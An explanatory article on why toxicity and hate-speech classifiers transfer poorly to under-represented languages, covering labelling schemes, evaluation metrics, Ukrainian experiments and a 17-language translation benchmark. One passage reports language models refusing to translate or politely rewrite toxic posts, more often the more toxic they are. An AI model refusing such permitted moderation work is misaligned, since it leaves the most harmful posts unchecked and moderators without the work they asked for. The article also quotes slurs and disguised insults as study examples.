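# Why toxicity and hate-speech classifiers transfer poorly to under-represented languages

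## What does it take to move a toxicity or hate-speech classifier into another language?

Toxicity and hate-speech classifiers are programs that label a piece of text, for example as "toxic" or "not toxic", or give it a score between 0 and 1 that someone later turns into a label. Social networks and news sites use them to hide comments or to decide which ones a human moderator sees first. Developers of large language models use them to filter training text and to grade a finished model's output.

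Most of the labelled examples used to train these classifiers are in English. *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages* (Röttger, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) reports that in May 2022 the largest public catalogue of such data listed 53 English datasets, and 57 for 24 other languages combined. A later survey, *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), ranked Italian and German next, far behind English, and found no decline in the English share. Anyone who wants a classifier for Ukrainian, Hausa or Bengali therefore tends to start from English data and transfer it to the new language. The resulting classifier is usually weaker than one trained on data in the target language. In *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026), Bokaei, Magdy and Webber trained a classifier in each of 14 languages and tested each one on all 14. On French posts, the English-trained classifier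 scored 78 out of 100 and the French-trained one scored 94.

Perspective API, for years the default toxicity tool in research, covers languages unevenly. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) in *Bye Bye Perspective API*. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists 18 supported languages, including Czech and Swedish but not Ukrainian, Bengali or Swahili. Detection can be weak even in a listed language. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. Jigsaw will end the service on 31 December 2026 and offers no direct help with migration, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so users need a replacement in any language.

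### How a classifier learns languages, then a task

Many of these classifiers start from an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its content. A common choice for work across languages is XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R), which Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. It was pre-trained on more than two terabytes of web text in 100 languages, split into word fragments from a single vocabulary of 250,000. The network learns by predicting hidden fragments from the ones around them, with a small correction to its weights after each error, so the text doesn't need to be labelled. Because every language shares the same weights, sentences with similar meanings in different languages tend to get partly similar numbers.

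Fine-tuning comes after pre-training. A developer adds a small output layer, feeds in labelled posts and adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels. This takes thousands of examples, whereas pre-training takes billions of words. Even if every labelled post is in English, the network can label a Ukrainian post because its pre-training included Ukrainian, but the label may be wrong.

XLM-R's pre-training samples each language with probability proportional to *p*^0.3, where *p* is the language's share of the corpus. A language with a thousand times as much text as another therefore appears only about eight times as often in training. This helps languages with little text, but only by repeating the same text more often.

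### What the label means

Researchers have no agreed definition of "toxic" to apply in another language. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) note in *From Specialization to Generalization* that very few computer-science papers on hate speech state which definition they use. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is likely to make somebody leave the conversation. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw's annotation scheme required only the rudeness or the effect, not both.

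*Toxicity Classification in Ukrainian* (Dementieva, Khylenko and colleagues, 2024) counts a text as toxic if it contains vulgar or profane words, whatever its message. One of its toxic examples is a tweet that uses an obscenity to complain that somebody's cats have taken over Twitter. Röttger and colleagues define hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one, with protection typically based on traits such as race, religion or gender identity. The cat tweet doesn't meet this definition. A politely worded demand to strip a religious minority of its citizenship would, but the Ukrainian rule would miss it because it contains no vulgar or profane words.

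Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues used a third scheme for *AfriHate* (2025), in which native speakers sorted tweets in 15 African languages into hate, abusive and neutral. The scheme includes politics as a ground for hate, and about three-quarters of the hateful tweets in Tigrinya have a political target. Röttger and colleagues do not include politics in their grounds, which follow American, British and EU law.

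Researchers who combine datasets have to settle on one labelling scheme despite these differences. Bokaei and colleagues kept only the hate label and counted everything else, including "offensive" and "abusive", as non-hate. Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Translate, then Detect*, deliberately pooled toxicity and hate-speech data because most evaluation sets use the terms almost interchangeably. An insult with no protected target can therefore be a negative example in one study and a positive one in the other, and this mismatch can be mistaken for a failure to transfer between languages. It is safer to keep the terms separate, using "toxicity" for rude, abusive or profane language in general and "hate speech" for abuse aimed at a protected group or at people for belonging to it.

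### Short of labels or short of text

"Low-resource" covers several conditions, and a language can have one without the others. *A Survey on Recent Approaches for Natural Language Processing in Low-Resource Scenarios* (2020) distinguishes between a lack of labels for the task, a lack of unlabelled text, and a lack of supporting data and tools such as machine translation.

Ukrainian has plenty of unlabelled text but is short of labels. The corpus used to train the multilingual model XLM-R holds 84.6 GiB of Ukrainian, compared with 300.8 GiB of English and 66.6 GiB of German. Yet Dementieva and colleagues found no labelled corpus of toxic Ukrainian when they began. Amharic has far less text but some labelled data. The XLM-R corpus holds 0.8 GiB of Amharic, and FineWeb-2, a large collection of web pages, has about 280,000 Amharic documents against 47.6 million Ukrainian ones. But AfriHate supplies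 nearly 5,000 Amharic tweets labelled by native speakers.

The XLM-R corpus has about 100 MiB of Oromo text, while Conneau and colleagues say that training a model of this kind usually takes at least a few hundred. Yorùbá, Igbo, Kinyarwanda and Zulu are not on XLM-R's language list. Collecting and labelling data is also harder for languages like these. Twitter's data interface supported no African languages except Amharic and Tigrinya, existing language-identification software often made mistakes on African social-media posts, and the big crowdsourcing sites had no annotators to hire. The AfriHate team therefore built its own language identifier and trained its own annotators.

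### Four routes, and native annotation

Input translation is the quickest method to set up. The system machine-translates each incoming post into English and passes the translation to an existing English classifier. Most papers call this translate-test, and the Ukrainian studies call it backtranslation. The method requires no training and no labelled data in the target language, but it does require a good translator for as long as the service runs.

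Translate-train, which means training on translated data, requires translation only once, before training. Dementieva and colleagues machine-translated English comments from a Jigsaw dataset into Ukrainian, kept the English labels, and fine-tuned XLM-R on 24,616 of the results. The resulting classifier takes Ukrainian text directly. This method assumes that the labels are still correct after translation. If a comment was toxic in English but its translation is not, the classifier is trained on a wrong label.

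A developer can also skip training and use a large language model to classify posts. The prompts in AfriHate define hate, abuse and neutral language, then give the model a tweet to label as one of the three. Zero-shot prompts include no solved examples, while the few-shot prompts include up to 20. The results depend on how well the model already handles the language, and a large model has to run for every post.

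The remaining route uses a multilingual encoder. The simplest approach is to fine-tune it on English labels and apply it to the target language without further changes. Another approach trains fewer parameters by freezing the encoder and inserting small trainable layers called adapters, some for a language and some for the task. The developer can then replace the English language adapter with a Ukrainian one at inference. Neither approach needs translation at inference, but the encoder or the adapter must have been trained on enough raw text in the target language.

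The alternative to all four is to collect posts in the language and pay people who speak it to label them. For the crowdsourced Ukrainian set of 5,000 labelled tweets, workers had to pass a language test, and each page of nine real tweets also had two control questions with known answers. For AfriHate, three or four annotators labelled each tweet, and the majority decided the label. Their agreement ranged from 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and Zulu, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is unanimity, so even native speakers label tweets more consistently in some languages than in others. The work is slow and expensive, and Röttger and colleagues add that reading abuse all day can harm annotators.

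### How to read the scores

Suppose a test set has 100 posts, 20 of them toxic, and a classifier flags 25. Its confusion matrix might look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts (20) | 15 | 5 |
| Harmless posts (80) | 10 | 70 |

The five misses leave people exposed to abuse, while the ten false alarms take down posts whose writers did nothing wrong. Muhammad and colleagues describe both problems in the Global South, where some regions have had no moderation and others keyword censorship. *Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, so a filter that blocks the word also removes friendly greetings between northerners. The same group can suffer both errors. Perspective over-flagged posts by and about LGBTQIA+ people and also missed much of the hate against marginalised groups.

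Precision is the share of flagged posts that are toxic, in this example 15/25 = 0.60. Recall is the share of toxic posts that the classifier flags, 15/20 = 0.75. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67, which is high only if both precision and recall are high. The same calculations for the harmless class give a precision of 70/75, a recall of 70/80 and an F1 of 0.90. Macro F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, 0.78. Accuracy is 85%, only five percentage points more than a program that never flags anything would get.

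Macro F1 gives such a program a low score. If a classifier gives every post the same label, and that label is correct for a share *p* of them, precision for that class is *p* and recall is 1, so F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). The other class scores zero. With two classes, the average is therefore *p*/(1 + *p*), which is 0.44 on the test above and 0.33 on a balanced one. On an Arabic test suite made up mostly of hateful cases, Röttger and colleagues report just 0.23 for never predicting hate. With three classes of equal size, as in AfriHate's scheme, giving every post the same label scores 0.17. A macro F1 of 0.40 is therefore only slightly better than this baseline on a balanced two-class test, but well above it on a balanced three-class test.

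AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a cut-off. It measures the probability that a random toxic post gets a higher score than a random harmless one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The matrix above contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs. If the classifier returns only labels, it ranks 15 × 70 = 1,050 pairs correctly and ties on 500, for an AUC of 1,300/1,600 = 0.81. If it returns graded scores, it may rank each of those tied pairs correctly or incorrectly, so the same matrix is compatible with any AUC from 0.66 to 0.97. An AUC and a macro F1 from different studies are therefore not comparable.

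A working system still needs a threshold above which it removes posts. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often chose one ad hoc, such as 0.7, and did not report it. At 0.7, the system would remove the English insult that scored 0.97 but leave up its Hindi equivalent, which scored 0.10. Using a single threshold for both languages could cause this failure even if the classifier ranked posts perfectly within each language.

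A classifier's score also depends on where the test posts come from. Bell and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on French social-media posts. Other posts from the same collection are in-distribution, while French video comments are out-of-distribution even though the language is the same, and the classifier will usually score lower on them. For most languages, no classifier trained on matching data exists, so classifiers are normally used out-of-distribution.

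Functional tests check for particular weaknesses using short, purpose-written cases. Each case tests one ability, such as recognising a slur or not flagging a negated insult. HateCheck provides such cases for English, and Multilingual HateCheck has around 3,000 in each of ten languages. A single case can reveal a fault that an average over thousands of ordinary posts would hide. In Jigsaw's own early evaluations, Perspective scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic.

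## What happened when the routes were compared in Ukrainian?

Dementieva and colleagues tried every route to a toxicity classifier in Ukrainian and also paid people who know the language to label tweets, so the routes can be compared directly. An XLM-R encoder fine-tuned on 3,000 of the crowd-labelled tweets scored 0.99 on other tweets from the same set, and no classifier built without those labels scored above 0.67. But the classifier fine-tuned on tweets scored only 0.62 on English comments machine-translated into Ukrainian, lower than one trained on translated data. *Cross-lingual Text Classification Transfer* (Dementieva, Khylenko and Groh, 2024) then applied the routes to two other tasks, where they ranked differently.

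### Three datasets, collected three ways

The researchers built the translated dataset from Jigsaw's English comments, merging the various labels for abuse into one "toxic" class. To choose between two translation systems, they had three native speakers check a sample of 50 texts. They picked Opus, an open-source system, because it kept more of the toxic vocabulary, and the speakers accepted 90% of its translations. Half of the 24,616 training comments are toxic, compared with 11% of the 52,294 test comments.

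For the keyword dataset, the researchers searched an existing corpus of Ukrainian tweets for words on a list of obscenities and slurs, and labelled a tweet toxic if it contained one. The harmless half consists of tweets without these words, plus sentences from news and fiction. The dataset has 12,606 training examples and about 4,200 test examples.

The crowd-labelled tweets come from the same corpus. Workers on the crowdsourcing platform Toloka read tweets of five to twenty words and said whether each contained insults or obscene words, for $0.10 a page. The researchers blocked anyone who got more than 60% of the questions with known answers wrong. This limit is lenient, since someone guessing at random would get about half wrong. The paper gives no figure for agreement between workers. The dataset has 3,000 tweets for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing, with toxic and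 harmless tweets in equal numbers.

For input translation, the researchers used a public English classifier, a version of the small encoder DistilBERT fine-tuned on toxic comments. For prompting, they gave the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, both from 2023, an English instruction and two solved examples in Ukrainian.

### The scores

The table gives F1 scores. Dementieva and colleagues do not name the averaging method, but most of their figures fit macro averages.

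| Method | Translated test | Keyword test | Crowd-labelled test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, prompted | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Mistral, prompted | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Adapters | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Input translation | not run | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| XLM-R, translated data | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| XLM-R, keyword data | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.48 |
| XLM-R, crowd labels | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The researchers left out input translation on the translated test because the English classifier might have seen the original comments in training.

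Among the methods that use no native labels, XLM-R trained on translated data scores highest on the crowd-labelled tweets, at 0.67, but input translation scores 0.65, and the difference is too small to mean much. Both have a macro recall of 0.68, which equals accuracy because the test set is evenly divided between the classes. Each therefore labelled about 680 of the 1,000 tweets correctly, with a sampling error of about three percentage points either way. The published precision and recall imply that the two methods make different mistakes, with input translation recognising around 94% of one class and 42% of the other, against about 84% and 52% for XLM-R. Macro averages cannot show which class is which. If input translation mostly missed toxic tweets, the obscenity was probably lost or softened in translation into English.

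Keyword data was a poor substitute for labels. XLM-R trained on it scored 0.99 on other keyword data but 0.48 on the crowd-labelled tweets, where it recognised nearly all of one class and about 15% of the other. The classifier may have learned the word list and missed insults that use other words. Or it may have learned to tell tweets from news and fiction. Every toxic training example was a tweet and some of the harmless ones were not, so a classifier that relied on this difference would flag almost everything in a test made only of tweets.

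### Figures that need correcting

LLaMA-2 had a precision of 0.24 and a recall of 0.50 on the crowd-labelled test. A program that gave every tweet the same label and was right 48% of the time would get the same precision and recall, and an F1 of 0.32. LLaMA-2 therefore probably gave nearly every tweet the same label. Its score shows that this prompt failed with this model, but doesn't measure how well the model can recognise Ukrainian obscenity.

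On the keyword test, LLaMA-2 is listed with a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.49 and an F1 of 0.67. These cannot all be right under one averaging method, because F1 cannot exceed the midpoint of precision and recall, which here is 0.58, whether for one class or averaged over classes. Dementieva and colleagues repeat the entry in their second study and add an accuracy of 0.67. The keyword test is almost evenly divided between classes, so macro recall should be nearly the same as accuracy, and 0.49 is probably a misprint for 0.67. Input translation has a similar error on this test. Its recall is listed as 0.56 and its accuracy as 0.63, but only 0.63 fits its F1 of 0.58. Correcting the two recall values would not change either F1 score.

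Mistral's scores on the crowd-labelled test have a more serious problem. Its precision of 0.56, recall of 0.68 and F1 of 0.52 cannot all be right, because on a test split evenly between two classes, macro precision cannot be lower than macro recall when recall is above 0.5. If the recall is right, F1 must be at least 0.64, which would put Mistral level with input translation. If the F1 is right, Mistral labelled no more than about 60% of the tweets correctly. The usual reading of this experiment, that prompting did clearly worse than translation, therefore depends on whether recall or F1 is wrong.

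The two papers also give different sizes for the encoder. A footnote links to XLM-R-large in the paper on toxicity alone and to XLM-R-base in the later one, whose limitations section says the experiments used only base and distilled models. Yet both papers report identical scores for adapters and for XLM-R trained on translated data. It is unclear which model size produced these scores, so they are a weak basis for comparison with other XLM-R results.

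### Why the order reverses on translated comments

The gap between F1 scores of 0.62 and 0.70 on the translated test hides most of the difference between the classifiers. Because only 11% of the comments are toxic, even a moderate rate of false alarms greatly lowers precision for every classifier. The published averages and class sizes allow rough estimates of the results for each class. XLM-R trained on translated data caught about 92% of the toxic comments, but only about 36% of its flags were correct. The version trained on crowd labels caught a little over a third of the toxic comments.

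Dementieva and colleagues suggest that some comments stopped being toxic when translated into Ukrainian, a change called label drift. The native-trained classifier would then be right to label them non-toxic, but the test would count those correct answers as errors. One of their examples makes this plausible, because "dumb asses" is translated as the Ukrainian for "stupid donkeys", which is still an insult but not obscene.

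Drift would have to be very common to explain by itself why the classifier misses nearly two-thirds of the toxic comments. The native speakers accepted 90% of the sampled translations, but they were judging translation quality, and a faithful translation can still be milder than the original. Mistral's results provide another check, because it was prompted only to detect obscene words. By the same kind of estimate, it flagged about 59% of the toxic translated comments and about 11% of the harmless ones. Many of the comments that the native-trained classifier missed therefore probably still contained language that Mistral flagged as obscene. Settling the question would require native speakers to relabel the translated comments, which the researchers did not have them do.

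Differences between the datasets could produce the same reversal without any drift. The crowd-labelled training and test tweets come from the same corpus, have the same length limit, and were labelled by the same pool of workers answering the same question. The translated comments come from another kind of site, and many of the printed examples are arguments between Wikipedia editors about articles and blocks. A classifier trained on short tweets would probably do worse on such comments even if they were originally in Ukrainian. The keyword test is a slightly fairer comparison, because neither the native-trained nor the translation-trained classifier learned from keyword data. On that test the native-trained classifier leads by 0.93 to 0.77, half its lead on the crowd-labelled test. It still has an advantage there, since the toxic tweets in both Ukrainian sets come from the same corpus.

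The paper's definition of toxicity, which covers only profanity, also matters. Ukrainian obscenities take many grammatical forms but draw on a fairly small stock of roots, so 3,000 examples may be enough to learn most of them. The experiment gives no evidence that 3,000 examples would yield 0.99 for politely worded hate speech. The English annotators also didn't follow this definition. The toxic comments in the translated data include a threat to kill people unless they unblock the writer, and a threat can be labeled toxic in Jigsaw's data without containing any swear words.

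The crowd workers' instructions were broader than the paper's definition because they included insults. One example sentence marked as offensive was a complaint about "juvenile degenerates" in a discussion thread. The prompt for LLaMA-2 and Mistral mentioned only obscene words, so a model that followed it exactly would label that sentence normal and be marked wrong. The researchers first used the labels "toxic" and "non-toxic" but switched to "obscene" and "normal" because accuracy rose.

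The prompting scores are also weak evidence about today's large language models. Both models were small even for 2023, and the Mistral version was a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Size and training may matter more than release date. The second study added a newer model, LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which scored 0.68 on the keyword test, barely above LLaMA-2 and below Mistral, but nobody ran it on the crowd-labelled tweets. *EmoBench-UA* (2025) tested newer models, including DeepSeek and EuroLLM (built for European languages), with instructions in both English and Ukrainian, but the task was detecting emotions, not toxicity.

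### Other tasks, another order

The second study reused the toxicity results and added two tasks. Formality classification separates formal from informal sentences. Natural language inference takes a pair of sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For both, Dementieva and colleagues translated large English datasets, with 209,124 training sentences for formality and 549,361 pairs for inference. They also assembled tests from text written in Ukrainian. The F1 scores on those tests, with the keyword test standing for toxicity, were:

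| Method | Toxicity | Formality | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, prompted | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Adapters | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Input translation with FLAN-T5 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| XLM-R, translated data | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.42 |

The researchers prompted FLAN-T5, a small language model from Google, in English with the translated text. In toxicity detection, input translation scored 0.68 with FLAN-T5, up from 0.58 with DistilBERT. A weak result for input translation can therefore come from the English classifier as much as from the translation.

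XLM-R trained on translated data ranks first in toxicity detection and last in formality classification. The paper calls its toxicity scores significantly superior to the alternatives on both tests, but that is too strong because the model ties with Mistral at 0.70 on the translated test and leads by two points on the keyword test.

Its failure in formality also differs in kind from the other results. Its precision of 0.25, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.33 on an evenly divided test again suggest that it gave every sentence the same label. On the translated formality test, its scores match those of labelling everything informal. The researchers suspect that translation erased the difference between formal and informal English. But Mistral and the adapters both scored 0.63 on the same translated sentences, so some of the difference survived, and XLM-R should have been able to learn part of it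 from over 200,000 examples. A failed training run seems more likely, so the formality scores are poor evidence against training on translated data in general.

The effect of the test set on the models' ranking is clearer in inference. On translated pairs, XLM-R scored 0.82 and Mistral 0.56, but on Ukrainian pairs XLM-R fell to 0.42 and Mistral rose to 0.69. The toxicity experiment shows a milder form of the same pattern, with XLM-R doing best on text that resembles its training data. The Ukrainian tests also have a weakness, because their classes come from different kinds of writing. In the formality test, the informal sentences are tweets and the formal ones come from Ukrainian and EU legal acts. The two are easy to tell apart, which probably explains much of Mistral's score of 0.94.

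### Ukrainian results since then

Later classifiers have also scored high on Ukrainian, mostly on the same data. Dementieva leads TextDetox, a shared task in which teams build systems that rewrite toxic text politely, and its organisers have released two versions of XLM-R-large fine-tuned on many languages at once. The *Multilingual Toxicity Classifier for 9 languages* (2024) has an F1 of 0.93 in Ukrainian, and the *Multilingual Toxicity Classifier for 15 Languages* (2025) has 0.96. The dataset card *Ukrainian Binary Toxicity Classification Datasets Collected via Crowdsourcing* lists the crowd-labelled tweets as part of TextDetox's multilingual data, so these scores are probably in-distribution as well. They show that the tweets are easy to classify after training on similar ones. The 2025 classifier scores only 0.56 in Amharic and 0.57 in Tatar.

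The training data of a ready-made Ukrainian classifier is worth checking. Toloka's *Toxicity detection* (2025), published by the company that supplied the crowd labels and sells such work, concludes that human annotation works best. It omits the 0.62 on translated comments and describes performance as near-perfect both in and out of domain. The model it recommends as the best Ukrainian classifier was released by the research group under the name ukr-detect. ukr-detect's *Binary toxicity classifier for Ukrainian* describes that model as XLM-R-base fine-tuned on "semi-automatically collected" data, with an F1 of 0.99 on its own test. This appears to mean the keyword data, in which case the recommended model is of the same kind as the one that scored 0.48 on crowd-labelled tweets. ukr-detect's *Ukrainian Toxicity Mitigation*, a collection of the group's releases, lists a separate XLM-R-large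 model for toxicity.

Darchuk, Zuban and colleagues in Kyiv tested Ukrainian toxicity detection with expert labels in *Toxicity Detection for Ukrainian-Language Texts in the TextAttributor System*, a paper for a November 2024 conference. They call the earlier Ukrainian results "somewhat controversial" because each approach did well on a different dataset. Their definition of toxicity is much broader and covers text that conveys negative facts and emotions. Their dictionary of distressing words includes "debt" and "nuclear". They trained fastText, a small and fast text classifier, on about 12,000 labelled documents and reached an F1 of 79.4%. LLaMA-3 reached 75.3% with a plain instruction and no training.

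That comparison does not show which method is better, because the test is too small. It has 68 texts, 34 of them toxic, and LLaMA-3's precision and recall correspond to 26 toxic texts caught and nine false alarms. LLaMA-3 would have matched fastText's score if it had caught one more toxic text and raised two fewer false alarms. Darchuk and colleagues also describe only a training set and a test set, so they may have chosen fastText's settings using the test texts, which would inflate its score. Still, prompting came much closer to a natively trained classifier here than in the tweet experiment, with a newer model and a task that depends less on swear words.

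The most recent test covers harms only partly related to toxicity. In *SITO*, Tuzhykov (2026) evaluated Tuteliq's commercial detection service on bullying, gambling harm and four kinds of fraud and manipulation. The service flagged 88.6% of harmful English messages and 92.6% of harmful messages written directly in Ukrainian. On 238 pairs of English messages and their Ukrainian translations, it classified only the English version correctly in four pairs and only the Ukrainian version correctly in seven. It also flagged 97.9% of harmful messages in Surzhyk, a widely spoken mixture of Ukrainian and Russian.

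Language models, mainly Claude and Gemini, wrote all of these messages, however, and one person reviewed the labels. On a small English control set written by a third model, Qwen, the share of harmful messages flagged fell to 67.9%, so the main results may overstate how well the service detects harm in text written by people. Tuteliq also engaged the company that paid for the study, although Tuzhykov reports that it had no editorial control. The service wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless messages in original Ukrainian, compared with 1.3% in English. All seven false alarms in Ukrainian were messages that closely copied a harmful one but left out the harmful part. Ukrainian had only 36 such messages, too few to tell whether the service classifies them less accurately in Ukrainian or whether the rewriting left some of the harm in.

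## When does translating each post into English work?

Input translation is most useful when a good translator covers the language and nobody has labelled suitable native posts. In the Ukrainian experiment, it came within two points of a classifier trained on translated data, but both scored far below a classifier trained on native labels. Bell and colleagues tested 17 languages in *Translate, then Detect*. Translating usually beat ready-made classifiers that read the original text, but the scores for six of the languages, all with relatively little web text, look wrong.

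### Where a toxic post can lose its toxicity

The English classifier receives only the translation, so it can't recover anything the translator dropped. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a report on machine translation for 1,600 languages, uses "deleted toxicity" for output with fewer toxic items than the source and "added toxicity" for output with more. The report concentrates on added toxicity because, in its developers' experience, users mind it more. For moderation, deleted toxicity matters at least as much because it lets abuse through.

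Some insults disappear even when the translation is correct. When a southern Nigerian uses *aboki* as an insult, an English classifier receives only the word "friend". Translation can also soften an insult. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (Ge, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o mini to translate posts from Singlish, a Singaporean creole that mixes English with Malay, Hokkien and other languages. On a scale from 1 to 5, raters gave the Malay translations an average of 4.09 and the Tamil ones 2.49. The raters found softened insults and polite substitutes in the Tamil, sometimes in sentences that otherwise had the right meaning. Only two people rated the Tamil, and the study didn't test translation into English, so it illustrates the error but doesn't show how often a moderation system would make it.

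Posts that mix scripts or languages cause a different problem. *HateCheckHIn* (2022), a set of functional tests for Hindi, includes a Devanagari sentence with the sexual insult *randi* in Latin letters. A translator that expects Devanagari may copy the word unchanged into the English sentence, where an English classifier is unlikely to recognise it. In *Is Hate Lost in Translation?* (2024), a study of hate against LGBTQIA+ people, GPT did significantly worse on mixed-language posts, and translating posts into English noticeably lowered its performance.

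People also disguise words to get past filters. One Brazilian commenter wrote "LA-DRÃO" for *ladrão* (thief) and "M.4LD.Y.T.A." for *maldita* (damned). Kobellarz and Silva (2022), in *Should We Translate?*, found that Microsoft's translator failed on such words. Perspective scored the Portuguese original high despite the odd spelling, but gave the English version a lower score.

A language model used as a translator may also refuse, returning an apology or nothing, which an English classifier will probably score as harmless. In *MultiSlav* (2025), a study of translation between Slavic and other languages, GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of sentences in a general test set and PaLM-2 for 0.12%. The target language mattered, since one English sentence about an exploding apartment was translated into Polish but triggered the content filter for Czech.

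Refusals to translate are unlikely to be spread evenly across posts. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hate speech politely. The models refused more often when the text was more toxic, and when it attacked people over nationality, religion or political ideology. If they refuse translations in the same pattern, the most toxic posts will be the most likely to go unmoderated. Sending every refused post to a human moderator would avoid this.

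Machine translation can also make harmless text toxic. *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (2023) gives the example of a girl who describes herself in English as "stocky", which the machine translates into Spanish as *estúpida*. The same kind of mistake when translating into English would produce a false alarm.

### How the errors compound

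Suppose 80% of toxic posts are still toxic after translation, and the English classifier flags 85% of those and 5% of the other 20%. Recall is then 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.69, which is 16 percentage points lower than if every toxic post had stayed toxic in translation.

A better classifier can recover only part of the loss. With the original translator, recall would rise to 0.77 if the classifier caught 95% of the toxic posts that survive translation, and to 0.80 if it made no mistakes on the English text. Keeping the old classifier but raising the share of toxic posts that survive translation to 95% would give 0.81.

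Translation also lowers precision when it makes harmless posts look toxic. Suppose this happens to 1% of harmless posts, and the classifier flags 85% of those and 5% of the rest. It then wrongly flags 5.8% of all harmless posts. Out of 1,000 posts, 100 of them toxic, the system catches 69 toxic posts and raises about 52 false alarms, for a precision of 0.57. Without translation errors, it would catch 85 and raise 45 false alarms, for a precision of 0.65.

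The 85% may be too high if it comes from a test on text that people wrote in English. Machine translations differ from such text in vocabulary and grammar, and a classifier that wasn't trained on them may handle them less well. Still, a recall of 0.69 can be the best available. A classifier that works in the original language is clearly better only if it catches more than 69% of toxic posts with no more false alarms.

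### The test in 17 languages

Bell and colleagues compared systems that a developer could assemble without training anything. They used eight toxicity classifiers from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and five translators: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Meta's dedicated translation model NLLB, and a version of Llama with extra training on translation. The test posts came from ten existing collections and were all written and labelled by people. The number of posts ranges from 500 in Hebrew to 21,000 in Portuguese.

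For each language, Bell and colleagues report the highest AUC achieved by any combination of translator and English classifier. They compare it with the AUCs of the best in-distribution and best out-of-distribution classifiers run on the original text. The table orders the languages by their number of documents in FineWeb-2, which Bell and colleagues use as a rough measure of a language's resources.

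| Language | Web documents (millions) | Translated | Out-of-distribution | In-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.3 | 0.99 | – | 0.88 |
| Kannada | 2.3 | 0.45 | 0.42 | – |
| Telugu | 2.8 | 0.49 | 0.43 | – |
| Malayalam | 3.4 | 0.45 | 0.38 | – |
| Tamil | 5.5 | 0.44 | 0.42 | – |
| Hebrew | 13.6 | 0.44 | 0.44 | – |
| Hindi | 20.6 | 0.44 | 0.46 | – |
| Thai | 35.9 | 0.67 | 0.57 | – |
| Ukrainian | 47.6 | 0.85 | 0.64 | – |
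| Arabic | 57.8 | 0.89 | 0.92 | – |
| Turkish | 88.8 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Portuguese | 189.9 | 0.79 | 0.69 | – |
| Italian | 219.1 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| French | 332.6 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Spanish | 405.6 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| German | 427.7 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Russian | 605.5 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

Translating each post into English beat the best out-of-distribution classifier in 13 of 16 languages. It beat the best in-distribution classifier in only three of seven languages, but the two approaches tied to two decimal places in French and Italian, and translation trailed by only 0.01 in Spanish. Training on matching data gave a clear advantage only in Russian.

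The English classifiers had an advantage in Turkish, Italian, French and Spanish. The test comments in these languages come from Jigsaw's multilingual dataset, and the classifier in the winning combination was trained on Jigsaw's English comments. Both datasets draw on discussions between Wikipedia editors, so scores are likely to be lower on posts that look less like those discussions.

The comparison also favours translation by giving it more attempts. Four of the eight classifiers read English, so five translators allow up to 20 combinations, while in Thai, Hebrew, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, only one classifier reads the language. Bell and colleagues chose the best combination using the test labels. A developer without labelled posts couldn't tell which one was best and might choose a much weaker one. When the researchers used the same multilingual DistilBERT classifier throughout,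 translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages. But they still picked the best translator for each language, so this removes only part of the advantage.

Ukrainian has one of the two largest gains, 0.85 against 0.64, but the table gives no in-distribution score for it. One of the eight classifiers was the TextDetox model for nine languages, which does well on these tweets after training on similar ones. A Ukrainian moderator therefore already had a stronger option than either of the two compared here.

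The difference between 0.85 in Ukrainian and 0.79 in Portuguese is weak evidence about the languages themselves, because their datasets and labelling schemes also differ. Bell and colleagues advise reading their results as general trends rather than claims about any one language.

### Do languages with less text gain less?

To look for a trend, the researchers used the same two classifiers throughout, toxic-bert for the translations and the multilingual DistilBERT for the originals. Whichever translator they used, translation helped least in the languages with the least web text, probably because translators have less text to learn from in these languages and make more mistakes, which are passed on to the English classifier. In the languages with quality estimates, the benefit increased with the estimated quality of the translations. NLLB's results depended more on the amount of web text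 and translation quality than the language models' results did.

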